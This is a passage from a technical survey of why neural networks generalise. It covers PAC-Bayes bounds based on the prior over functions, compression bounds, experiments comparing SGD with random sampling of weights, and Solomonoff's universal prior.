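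Random LSTMs are less sensitive than random functions on average, but they also favour at least one function that is as sensitive as possible, parity. It was over 60,000 times as common among them as under a uniform choice of function. The likely reason is that an LSTM applies the same weights at every step, so it can compute parity by repeating one short rule along the string, which is to flip a stored bit whenever it reads a 1.

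## PAC-Bayes bounds built on the prior over functions

The marginal likelihood P(U) is the probability that a network with random weights fits the whole training set. It measures how well the network's bias toward smooth or compressible functions matches the data. A PAC-Bayes theorem uses P(U) to calculate an upper limit on the network's error.

### What a bound guarantees

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a classifier's error on new inputs, computed from the training data without a test set. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where the small number δ allows for an unusually misleading training set. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the theory assumes the training examples and the new inputs are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. Theorists call a bound of 100% or more vacuous, because it holds for every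 classifier. With two equally common classes, even a bound of 50% guarantees nothing better than random guessing.

David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes theorems in the late 1990s, and Valle Pérez and colleagues use a tighter version from 2001. It takes any prior P over functions, as long as the choice of P doesn't depend on the training data, and compares it with the distribution Q from which the learner picks its function. The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

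KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(f) ln(Q(f) / P(f)),

which is large when the learner favours functions that are improbable under the prior. If Q is the posterior, then Q(f) = P(f)/P(U) for every function that fits. The ratio inside the logarithm is always 1/P(U), so the divergence is ln(1/P(U)). For a learner that fits all m training examples, the theorem becomes

−ln(1 − error) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1),

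where the error is an average over functions drawn from the posterior.

A rough calculation with 10,000 training examples shows why a high P(U) limits the error. A function that is wrong on 20% of inputs fits all the examples, if they are drawn at random, with probability 0.8^10,000, or about e^(−2,231). Averaged over possible training sets, the functions that are at least this bad but still fit the data have a total prior probability of at most e^(−2,231). If all the functions that fit have a total prior probability of P(U) = e^(−1,000), the bad ones make up at most about e^(−1,231) of the posterior, unless the training set is extraordinarily unrepresentative.

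With δ = 0.05, the term ln(2m/δ) is 12.9. The right-hand side is then 1,012.9 / 9,999 = 0.1013, and the error is at most 9.6%. A probability of e^(−1,000), or about one in 10^434, is far higher than the 2^(−10,000) that a uniform prior gives to any two-class labelling of 10,000 inputs. For the uniform prior, ln(1/P(U)) is 6,931 and the upper limit on the error is 50%, the same as random guessing.

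### One function, many weight settings

Most PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks use distributions over weights instead of functions. Typically, Q is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. This makes the KL divergence larger than it needs to be, because many other weight settings give the same function.

Swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the list of weights but not the function. The seven-input network from the sampling experiments has two hidden layers of 40 units, so its hidden units can be ordered in (40!)² ways. If Q covers only one ordering, its KL divergence is higher by ln((40!)²) ≈ 221 than if it covers all of them equally. This arbitrary choice of ordering therefore adds about 318 bits, while the full truth table of any Boolean function of seven inputs takes only 128 bits.

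Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) prove in *Generalization bounds for deep learning* that the KL divergence between two distributions over weights is never smaller than the divergence between the distributions over functions they produce. The two divergences are equal if Q is the prior restricted to all the weight settings that fit the training data. The improvement therefore comes from counting the whole fitting region instead of a small neighbourhood around one solution.

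### The cost of coding the labels

P(U) also has a meaning in terms of data compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the training images and know the prior, and the sender has to transmit the labels. An ideal code needs −log₂ P(U) bits. In the example above, that is 1,443 bits for 10,000 labels, compared with 10,000 bits if each label were a coin flip. Apart from small corrections, the bound is

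error ≤ 1 − 2^(−bits per label).

The sender can also transmit the labels one at a time. Each label then takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the posterior from the earlier examples gives that label, and the bits add up to the same total. Labels take few bits if the prior, updated on the examples so far, usually predicts the next one.

The training labels can have a short code even if no single function that fits them is very probable, because P(U) sums the probabilities of all the functions that fit, and many small probabilities can add up.

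### How the bounds compare with real errors

To estimate P(U), Louis's group uses the Gaussian-process approximation from its CIFAR-10 experiment, which treats the network as infinitely wide. For complicated architectures, Valle-Pérez and Louis estimate the correlations between outputs from a sample of random networks. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of examples, which limits the method to about 100,000 examples. The estimate of P(U) can be off by a huge factor without changing the bound much, because the bound depends only on the logarithm of P(U). If ln(1/P(U)) is 1,100 instead of 1,000, the bound rises from 9.6% to 10.5%.

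Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the bounds on training sets of 10,000 images from datasets including Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small pictures of clothing. They merged each dataset's ten classes into two groups of five.

| Dataset | Network | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 7.1% | 17.5% |
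| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds rank the three datasets correctly but are much less informative for CIFAR-10. With δ = 0.05, the convolutional network's bounds imply a negative log probability under the prior of about 2,060 bits for the MNIST labels and about 9,550 bits for the CIFAR-10 labels, the latter less than 5% below the value for coin flips. For the fully connected network, the CIFAR-10 value is about 10,500 bits, so by this estimate random weights are less likely than coin flips to produce the labels. The trained network still classifies about two thirds of new images correctly. This is possible because confident mistakes can push the negative log probability above one bit per label, but the bound does not predict that this network will beat guessing.

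As the researchers replaced more of the training labels with random ones, the bounds also rose with the true error, and the estimated P(U) fell by many orders of magnitude. This supports their claim that functions that generalise are far more probable than functions that only memorise.

The results depend on the spread of the random weights, which the researchers chose for each architecture. With a smaller spread for the fully connected network, the bound wrongly ranked MNIST as harder than Fashion-MNIST. When they used the much smaller spread measured in networks after SGD training, the bounds exceeded 50% at every level of label noise. Choosing the best of k priors after seeing the data adds only ln k to the numerator, so this tuning hardly affects the guarantee, but it weakens the link between the prior in the bound and the networks people train. The researchers suggest that SGD may have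 a stronger bias towards good solutions than random weights.

Valle-Pérez and Louis later ran more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures on five image datasets. The bound generally ranked the datasets correctly once the training sets were large enough. It also correctly ranked three versions of a convolutional network that differed in whether and how they pooled, or merged, neighbouring values. Average pooling was best, followed by maximum pooling and then no pooling. Among the most advanced architectures, the bound correlated with test error, but the differences were small enough that approximation errors could explain the exceptions.

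The bound also followed learning curves, which show how error falls as the training set grows. For deep networks the error often follows a power law, b·m^(−α), where α depends mostly on the dataset. Label-by-label coding explains why the bound should fall at the same rate. When the posterior is usually right, the cost of the next label in natural-log units is roughly the current error rate, so the total cost is approximately

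b·1^(−α) + b·2^(−α) + … + b·m^(−α) ≈ b·m^(1−α) / (1 − α).

Dividing by m gives the error rate multiplied by 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, for example, the bound approaches about twice the true error. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove this for large training sets, under an additional assumption about how much the errors vary. In their experiments, the exponents estimated from the bound correlated well with the measured ones, though the values differed somewhat.

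Bounds based on trained weights do worse on this kind of test. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. A well-regarded weight-based PAC-Bayes measure gave almost the same values for all three datasets, while the bound from P(U) ranked them correctly. Another measure, the path norm, changed by several orders of magnitude when they switched optimiser or learning rate, although the test error barely changed. The bound from P(U) doesn't depend on the optimiser, so it is stable under such changes, but it also can't explain any difference that the optimiser makes.

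### From the posterior to a trained network

The 2018 bound applies to the average error of functions drawn from the posterior, but a user has one network, trained by SGD. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove a version for a single draw. For all but a fraction δ of training sets, a function drawn from the posterior satisfies

−ln(1 − error) < [ln(1/P(U)) + ln m + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (m − 1)

with probability at least 1 − γ. In the example with 10,000 examples, setting γ to 0.05 gives a limit of 9.7%, almost the same as the limit on the average.

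This version can also hold when SGD does not match the posterior closely. Suppose SGD's probability of finding any given function is at most 10^43 times that function's posterior probability. Functions that exceed the limit have a total posterior probability of at most γ, so SGD finds one of them with probability at most 10^43 × γ. Setting γ to 5 × 10^(−45) keeps this to at most 5%, and the limit rises only to 10.5%. The bound could still fail if SGD strongly favoured functions that are almost impossible under the posterior, so its use for trained networks depends on experiments that compare SGD with the posterior.

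The Gaussian process is a further limitation because it describes an infinitely wide network whose hidden layers do not adapt to the data during training. Finite networks can adapt in this way, which is called feature learning. Zhang and Louis accept that their bound may measure the performance of the matching Gaussian process more than that of the network. They defend it as a benchmark on datasets where the two perform similarly, but expect it to be less reliable where feature learning matters.

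### Compressing the network instead

Another family of bounds codes the trained network itself. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, use a prior that gives a network with a compressed description of l bits a probability of about 2^(−l), a practical stand-in for the universal prior. ln(1/P) for the chosen network is then about l ln 2, plus a small term for stating the length. To make l small, they train the network in a special way:

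1. Choose random starting weights and a random matrix that turns a short list of numbers into changes to all the weights.
2. Train only the short list.
3. Round its entries to a few shared values, and train the entries and the values together.
4. Compress the rounded list with a code that uses fewer bits for common values.

On MNIST with all ten classes, their best network took up 0.38 kilobytes, about 3,000 bits, and its error bound was 11.6%, compared with 46% for the previous compression bound. The bound was 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 93.5% on ImageNet, where guessing gives errors of 90% and 99.9%. These bounds are better than guessing but still loose. For comparison, the Inception network in the random-label experiment had a true CIFAR-10 error of about 14%.

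Shuffling the labels removed the guarantee, because a network that fitted them took more space than the training labels. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels instead, a convolutional network became much harder to compress. Its bound became worse than that of a fully connected network, which the shuffle didn't affect. Compressed size therefore depends on the architecture and doesn't measure program length in general. A general-purpose program could undo a fixed shuffle of CIFAR-10's 1,024 pixel positions with a list of about 8,800 bits, but a convolutional network has no built-in way to do so.

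Error bounds can be much lower if the prior depends on some of the training data. With such priors, Lotfi and colleagues obtained bounds of 1.4% on MNIST and 16.6% on CIFAR-10. But they argue that these bounds explain little, because most of the learning happens while constructing the prior. Testing that prior on the remaining examples, as one would with an ordinary validation set, gives a similar guarantee.

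Zhang and Louis object that even the bounds with data-independent priors are tight for the wrong reason, because they mainly measure the quality of the compression scheme. Rounding leaves the compressed networks with a large training error, which rises towards the test error as the training set grows, while the KL term hardly changes. This objection is serious because ordinary networks generalise while fitting their training data almost perfectly. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only the compressed network, and that their method favours smaller models although larger ones tend to generalise better.

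Later work extended compression bounds to language models. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gives bounds for models with over 800 million weights and reports that larger models compressed better and had better bounds. But according to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), the early bounds held only for compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. Those bounds counted each document as one example, so there were too few examples for a tight bound without drastic compression. The 2024 work instead counts tokens, the word fragments a model predicts one after another, and obtains non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights.

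### More data can justify a more complex function

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use coding costs to predict which function a network will learn. They start from a two-part code, which first describes a model p and then uses it to code N labels. Up to a constant, the expected cost is

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D(p) is the number of bits per label wasted because the model's predictions aren't ideal. With little data, L(p) dominates and a simple model is cheapest. With more data, a complex model can be worth its longer description.

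Suppose a rule based on an image's colour takes 100 bits to describe and 0.20 extra bits per label, while a rule based on shape takes 2,000 bits to describe and 0.01 extra bits per label. The colour rule takes fewer bits in total up to 10,000 examples, and the shape rule takes fewer beyond that. A third rule that takes 20,000 bits to describe and no extra bits per label has the smallest total after 1.8 million examples.

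Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to sort handwritten digits into small and large. The digit's shape determined the label, apart from added noise. Its colour was an easier clue, but the link between colour and label varied between the environments, or sources of data, in the training set. Each image also had a watermark from a collection specific to its environment, so a network that memorised the watermarks could tell which environment an image came from and use that to predict the label better. The researchers report that, as the amount of training data grew, the networks changed which features they used in line with the predictions of the two-part code.

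This is evidence that code lengths can predict what networks learn, but not that networks are biased towards short programs in general. Marty and colleagues define the ideal L(p) by Kolmogorov complexity, but they estimate it with a learner-based coding method, and they note that the result depends on what that learner already learns easily. For example, a learner biased towards smooth functions gives those functions short descriptions.

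### Smooth and algorithmic priors get the same guarantee

The PAC-Bayes theorem holds for any prior chosen independently of the training data, and it doesn't involve simplicity. It therefore doesn't provide the theorem about the simplicity of a single function that Sterkenburg and colleagues say is lacking. A high P(U) means that the prior suits the data, whether the prior favours smooth functions, short programs or something else.

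The cosine network described earlier, which gives every input bit the same weight, computes parity on 20-bit inputs in one of every 80 random draws. For a training set of 1,000 random strings labelled by parity, P(U) is therefore at least 1/80, and the bound limits the error to 1.5%. A smooth prior could give the same 1.5% bound on a smooth target. The cosine network's guarantee comes from a prior that favours an algorithm, but it covers only new 20-bit strings drawn in the same way, not strings of 21 bits.

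The digit experiment shows how such a guarantee can mislead. On new images from the same mixture of environments, a network that uses the watermarks predicts better than one that uses only shape, so with enough data it can also have a smaller upper bound on its error. In an environment with unfamiliar watermarks, or a different link between colour and label, it may misclassify images that the shape rule would classify correctly.

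## Whether gradient descent keeps the bias of random weights

The prior over functions describes networks with random weights, but the networks people use are trained by gradient descent. The prior can explain how trained networks generalise only if training preserves most of its bias. A strict version of this idea is that SGD finds each function about as often as random sampling does when only weights that fit the training data are kept. The *volume hypothesis* is that weight settings that generalise well fill most of the volume in weight space occupied by settings that fit the training data. If so, an optimiser that samples this volume fairly evenly will usually find a setting that generalises well.

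### Counting what SGD finds

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues tested the strict version by comparing the posterior P(f | S) with P_SGD(f | S), the probability that SGD ends at f when it starts from random weights.

Their main experiment used 10,000 MNIST digits, labelled odd or even, and a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. They defined a function as the network's list of labels for 100 test images. To estimate P_SGD, they trained the network a million times, each time from new random weights. They stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, and counted how often each list of labels came up.

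The researchers estimated the posterior using the Gaussian process for an infinitely wide network, because random weights would practically never fit 10,000 images. For networks trained with mean squared error, they treated the two labels as target values of −1 and +1, drew a million sets of outputs from the Gaussian process conditioned on those targets, and converted each set to labels. They couldn't sample this way for cross-entropy loss, so they approximated P(f) and P(U) separately and divided P(f) by P(U).

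There are 2^100 possible lists of labels, so their average posterior probability is about 10^(−30). Yet the same few tens of lists made up 90% of the probability under both SGD and the Gaussian process. The two methods' probabilities for a frequent list usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 lists that both methods produced accounted for 97.70% of SGD's runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process's draws. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

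Agreement was similar but often looser for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, for an LSTM that classified film reviews, on a small set of ionosphere measurements, and with four variants of SGD. Adding max pooling to a convolutional network raised the probability of its most accurate list under both methods, so the posterior reflected at least one improvement in architecture.

Even with 2^100 possible lists, the agreement is less surprising than it looks. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a whole list is close to the product of 100 probabilities, one for each image. If two methods mislabel each image at about the same rate, they will also give the lists similar probabilities. With average errors below 2%, both methods label most of the images correctly almost every time.

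The experiment also covers only frequent functions. The researchers calculated the posterior probability of lists with many deliberate errors and found that it fell exponentially as the number of errors rose. SGD never produced most of these lists, so they could only conjecture that SGD's probabilities fall in the same way.

The version with mean squared error conditions on raw outputs near −1 and +1, whereas guess and check accepts any output with the right sign. The cross-entropy comparison uses only the sign, and the agreement there was looser. The researchers suggest that errors in their approximation may explain this.

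### Where training departs from the posterior

SGD follows slopes in weight space, so it isn't guaranteed to match a random sample. Mingard and colleagues justify the match with a heuristic argument. If one function fills 10^20 times as much of weight space as another, SGD can probably reach it from many more starting points. They point to a similar effect in RNA, where the shapes that random sequences often produce also tend to evolve first.

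The argument depends on large differences in volume, and trained networks and the Gaussian process agreed less when the researchers reduced those differences. They gave 20% of the MNIST training images random labels, which weakens the posterior's bias toward accurate functions. The average error was then 13.4% for trained networks, more than twice the Gaussian process's 5.80%. The lists that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process's draws but only 24.3% of the training runs.

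Training settings also affect generalisation, although the posterior doesn't depend on them. With the Adam optimiser and cross-entropy loss, increasing the batch size from 32 images to 512 raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Multiplying the learning rate by four then reduced the error to 2.14%. With mean squared error as the loss, larger batches improved generalisation.

In his 2025 thesis, Mingard returns to the question and answers, "Depends on the neural network". His unpublished follow-up experiments include a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Its average performance was within 1.4 percentage points of the matching Gaussian process, but their error rates on individual images differed. The Gaussian process misclassified two of the images about 75% of the time, compared with about 5% for the trained network. Mingard attributes the difference to feature learning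 and concludes that P(f) alone is not enough to understand generalisation.

Another of his experiments shows how training can beat random sampling without learning new features. He trained tanh networks on MNIST, starting from the large random weights that had weakened the simplicity bias on Boolean functions. At a weight scale of 5, a single draw from the Gaussian process misclassified 41.0% of test images on average, while a network trained with Adam misclassified 9.81%. But a majority vote over many draws would have misclassified only about 10%. The trained network was therefore closer to the average of the posterior than to a typical draw from it.

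The prior still determines that average. A trained network can therefore keep the bias of random weights and still generalise much better than a random network that fits the same data.

### Training without gradients

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022) proposed the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. They used guess and check on finite-width networks, drawing random weights until a network fit the training data, and argued that the resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. They concluded that SGD's own bias is a secondary effect.

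Guess and check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training set, is practical only for very small training sets. It needs about 1/P(U) draws to find one fitting network, where P(U) is the probability that a randomly drawn network fits the training set. If a random network had an independent 50% chance of matching each label in a two-class problem, fitting 16 examples would take about 65,000 draws and fitting 32 would take about four billion.

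Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and disputed the result. They object mainly to the starting weights, which Chiang and colleagues drew uniformly between −1 and 1. These weights give much larger outputs than the usual starting weights do. The scale doesn't affect guess and check, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network leaves every label the same.

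The scale of the weights matters a great deal for SGD. The cross-entropy loss for a correctly labelled example is ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the output for the right class minus the output for the wrong one. The slope of this loss has size 1/(1 + e^z), which is about 0.5 when z is near 0 and about 0.00005 when z is 10. With large weights, z is large as soon as the label is right, so SGD almost stops changing the weights and has little chance to move the boundary between the classes further from the training images.

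Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 small convolutional networks from SGD and 2,000 from guess and check, all of which fitted the same 16 MNIST images of 0s and 7s. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, SGD rose to 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same. The earlier agreement therefore came from starting weights that made SGD perform worse.

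Peleg and Hein also criticised how Chiang and colleagues compared losses. Scaling up a ReLU network lowers its loss without changing any predicted label, so a fair comparison has to remove the effect of scale. Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by a product of the sizes of the weight matrices. Peleg and Hein argue that this distorts comparisons between networks of different widths, and they divide instead by the steepest slope of the output that they find on the training and test images. Their main conclusions rest on test accuracy, which scaling does not affect.

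These results contradict the volume hypothesis for tiny training sets, because the functions that SGD finds must fill only a small part of the fitting region. Guessing would score 50% on this task. Guess and check, which uses random weights and no gradients, adds about 33 percentage points, and well-initialised SGD adds another 13 or 14.

### Larger training sets

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*. They adapted methods that physicists use to simulate molecules to estimate how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. According to the summary in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), in many of the models, most weight settings with low training loss performed at least as well on test data as those found by carefully tuned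 SGD. In one example, this advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues noticed that Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues used far more. To cover the range between them, Pakman's group studied networks in which every weight is either −1 or +1, so volume is just the number of weight settings. Their base network has 75,958 weights and sorts images into ten classes.

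Nobody can check all 2^75,958 settings, and random draws would practically never fit 600 images. The researchers used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy. It keeps a running estimate g(A, Q) of the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, and repeats these steps:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
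2. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1.
3. Multiply the estimate for the current pair of accuracies by a fixed factor greater than 1.

The estimates for common pairs rise quickly, which steers the search towards rare pairs. When the search visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts. The algorithm then repeats the process with a smaller factor to refine the estimates. The longest of these runs took 645 hours.

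By these counts, almost all weight settings that fit every training image have a test accuracy close to a single value. The table compares that value with the average accuracy of trained binary networks on MNIST. The wider network has twice as many units in its hidden fully connected layer.

| Training images | Network | Random sampling | SGD | Full-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
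| 30 | Wider | 30.9% | 58.0% | 59.5% |
| 300 | Base | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 300 | Wider | 68.7% | 83.6% | 84.1% |
| 600 | Base | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1% | 87.3% | 89.0% |

For the base network, SGD's lead over random sampling shrank from 27.4 percentage points with 30 training images to 6.7 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the training set grows. They think this reconciles the earlier studies.

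The evidence that SGD's lead shrinks steadily with more images is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Most of the decrease happened between 30 and 300 images. From 300 to 600, the lead grew in three of the six combinations of network and dataset. SGD's results also varied a lot between runs, with a spread of 8.0 points for the base network at 300 images and 4.1 at 600. At 600 images, SGD's lead was largest for the wider network on both datasets, at 10.2 points on MNIST and 11.7 on Fashion-MNIST.

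A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy, so it helps to compare the ratio of their errors instead. On MNIST, the base network's error under random sampling was 1.7 times its error under full-batch gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times with 600, so by this measure the advantage of gradient descent grew. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The experiments therefore don't show whether the advantage would disappear on the full training sets of 60,000 images.

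The binary weights also limit the comparison. Gradient descent can't take small steps between −1 and +1, so the researchers trained with BinaryConnect, which keeps real-valued weights and rounds them to compute the outputs. An optimiser on ordinary weights might do better or worse relative to random sampling.

### Theorems about guess and check

The theoretical case for guess and check resembles the argument behind the PAC-Bayes bounds. Suppose that one random draw gives the true function with probability p. Guess and check then needs at most about 1/p draws on average before it finds a function that fits. Each draw is wrong on at least a fraction ε of inputs and still fits all m examples with probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, so the chance that guess and check stops at such a function is at most about

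(1/p) × (1 − ε)^m.

This is small when m is large compared with ln(1/p)/ε. The total number of weights doesn't appear, except through its effect on p.

In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) report that typical interpolating networks generalise when a narrow "teacher" network produces the labels and a larger network with random weights has to fit them. In this case p is not too small, which helps to explain the result. Suppose the large network computes the teacher's function whenever 1,000 yes-or-no choices about its weights come out right, whatever the remaining weights are. Then p is at least 2^(−1,000), and by the general argument, 10,000 examples keep the error below 7% with 95% probability. If the network also has to switch off every extra unit, each one lowers p, so the guarantee gets weaker as the network gets wider.

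Berchenko (2024) proves a similar result for random formulas instead of networks in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*. He draws a large random tree, makes each branching point AND or OR with equal probability, and puts a random input or its negation at each leaf. If there are n inputs and the smallest tree for a target has L gates, a random tree computes the target with probability at least about (8n)^(−L). Guess and check therefore generalises when L is small compared with the number of examples divided by log n.

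His example uses black-and-white images of 784 pixels and a million training examples. Ignoring constant factors, he estimates that guess and check avoids overfitting for targets of up to about 350,000 gates. With the constants included, his proof guarantees 90% accuracy for targets of up to about 12,000 gates. The guarantee doesn't cover parity, because the parity of n bits needs a tree with at least n² leaves, about 615,000 for 784 pixels.

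For very wide networks, Berchenko argues that gradient descent and guess and check produce the same distribution of functions. This claim is too strong if gradient descent trains all the layers. Mingard and colleagues compared samples from the neural tangent kernel, which describes such training, with samples from the random-network Gaussian process. Average errors were close, at 1.69% and 1.61%, but only 77.5% of the Gaussian process's draws were functions that also appeared in the tangent-kernel sample.

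Berchenko finds a different bias in deep, narrow networks. Under several restrictive assumptions, including fewer training examples than input dimensions and training inputs at right angles to one another, guess and check behaves like a nearest-neighbour rule. It gives a new input the output of one training example, and is more likely to choose an example that points in a similar direction. This preference for smoothness doesn't depend on program length.

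Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove that guess and check generalises worse as width increases in the simple settings they study. They believe this is the first case in which anyone has proved it inferior to gradient descent. They also prove that it improves with depth. Experiments on the effects of width and depth give conflicting results:

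| Study of guess and check or random sampling | Effect of more width | Effect of more depth |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein, up to 32 examples | Little change | Worse |
| Alexander and colleagues, theorems | Worse | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues, 30 to 600 examples | Mostly better | Mixed |

The studies use different networks, weights and tasks, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But they rule out the general claim that the volume hypothesis becomes more accurate as networks get larger. Peleg and Hein found that SGD improved with width even though guess and check did not, and they attribute the improvement to the larger margins that SGD leaves between the training examples and the class boundary. Networks used in practice are usually wide, so the effect of width may matter more than the exact gap at 16 examples.

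### Estimating the volume around a trained network

For larger networks, researchers can start from a trained network and estimate how much of weight space behaves like it. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, did this for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. They counted another weight setting as equivalent if the KL divergence between its predictions and the model's averaged less than 0.01 nats. They estimated that a random draw from the distribution of starting weights would give an equivalent setting about once in 10^360,000,000 attempts.

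Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume of the region in weight space where a network's behaviour stays nearly the same. They pick random directions and measure how far the weights can move in each before the behaviour changes too much. The region is very long in a few directions and thin in most others, so random directions nearly always miss the long ones, and the simplest form of the estimate is typically too small by millions of orders of magnitude. They improve it by sampling the flatter directions more often, using information that the Adam optimiser already collects, but they don't know how close the new estimate is to the true volume.

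When the negative logarithm of the volume is interpreted as the amount of information in the network, the estimate for Pythia 31M is about 1.2 billion bits. Storing its 31 million weights at 32 bits each takes only about 1.0 billion, which suggests that the volume estimates are still quite inaccurate. They are therefore more useful for comparing networks than as actual probabilities.

One such comparison supports the volume hypothesis. The researchers trained two image networks with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10. They "poisoned" one by rewarding it for poor performance on a separate set of images while still fitting it to the training data. Early in training, the poisoned network had the larger volume. After about 30,000 steps its volume fell below the other network's, at about the time its performance on new images became clearly worse. But this is only one deliberately damaged network,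 and its smaller volume doesn't show that volume is the reason ordinary training avoids such solutions.

Scherlis and Belrose think the strict claim that training samples from the Bayesian posterior is probably false for real networks. Gradient descent moves faster in steep directions than in flat ones, so it doesn't spread out in proportion to volume even within one low-loss region. They find it more plausible that the probability of training ending in a given region is proportional to that region's volume, but their experiments don't test this directly.

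### What the evidence supports at each scale

In small networks, SGD does not always match random sampling of weights. The two differ with noisy labels, with large starting weights, and on CIFAR-10 images even when their average accuracy is similar. With few examples, random sampling is clearly worse than well-initialised SGD, but random networks that fit the data still do much better than chance. In the binary-weight experiments with 600 MNIST images, random sampling scored 75.0% with the base network, compared with 10% for chance, and gradient descent added another 7 to 14 points. The bias of random weights is therefore enough to explain why these networks generalise at all, while the optimiser removes much of the remaining error.

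Even a perfect match between SGD and the posterior on these image tests would not show whether training prefers smooth functions or short programs.

No one has made this comparison at the scale of language models. Randomly drawing weights can't find a model that fits the data, and the space of possible outputs is too large for counting repeated functions to work. No model can predict every next token either, because the same opening words can continue in several ways. A posterior for language models therefore has to weight functions by their loss instead of discarding all those that make an error.

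The estimated volume of Pythia 31M shrinks during training, as one would expect of a model that is learning more. This doesn't show how often training would produce other models with the same loss. Scherlis and Belrose propose measuring the set of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. Comparing the probability of starting in that set with the volume of the final region would test the hypothesis directly, but they leave that measurement to future work.

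## Short programs, small circuits and the universal prior

The strongest case that networks favour short programs, and not only smooth functions, comes from comparing deep learning with Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter programs. Two recent theorems support the comparison by relating the size of a network's weights to the length of the shortest program, or the size of the smallest circuit, that computes the same function.

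### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff published his prior in 1964 as part of a general method for predicting sequences. As in Levin's coding theorem, coin flips supply the program for a universal computer, but here the program may go on printing forever. Let M(x) be the probability that the output begins with x. In the form that Sterkenburg (2026) gives in *Solomonoff Induction*,

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

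where the sum runs over every string of flips p that is just long enough to make the output begin with x, and |p| is its length in bits. The predicted probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

Suppose a 10-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 30-bit program prints 01 fifty times and then only 0s. After 100 symbols, both programs still match the data, but the first has about a million times the weight of the second. If these were the only two programs, M would assign a probability close to 1 to the pattern continuing.

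M is also a weighted average of all computable predictors, which limits how much worse it can do than any one of them. A predictor's log loss is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the symbol that came next, summed over the sequence. If a predictor has weight w in the average, M's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most log₂(1/w) bits on any sequence, however long. For a weight of 2^(−200), that is at most 200 bits, or 0.0002 bits per symbol over a million symbols.

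No computer can calculate M, and no computable predictor can have the same guarantee. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol that the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor, so the sequence is computable, yet the predictor never does better on it than guessing. A neural network is a computable predictor, so it fails in this way on some computable sequence.

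A network's prior can therefore resemble the universal prior only in part. Mingard, Rees and colleagues describe the similarity as qualitative. Both priors include every hypothesis in principle and give exponentially more probability to simpler ones.

### Compressible labels and compressible sequences

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) made an early argument for the resemblance in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They claim that real datasets have low Kolmogorov complexity, that neural networks are biased toward low complexity too, and that this match lets one kind of model work in many fields.

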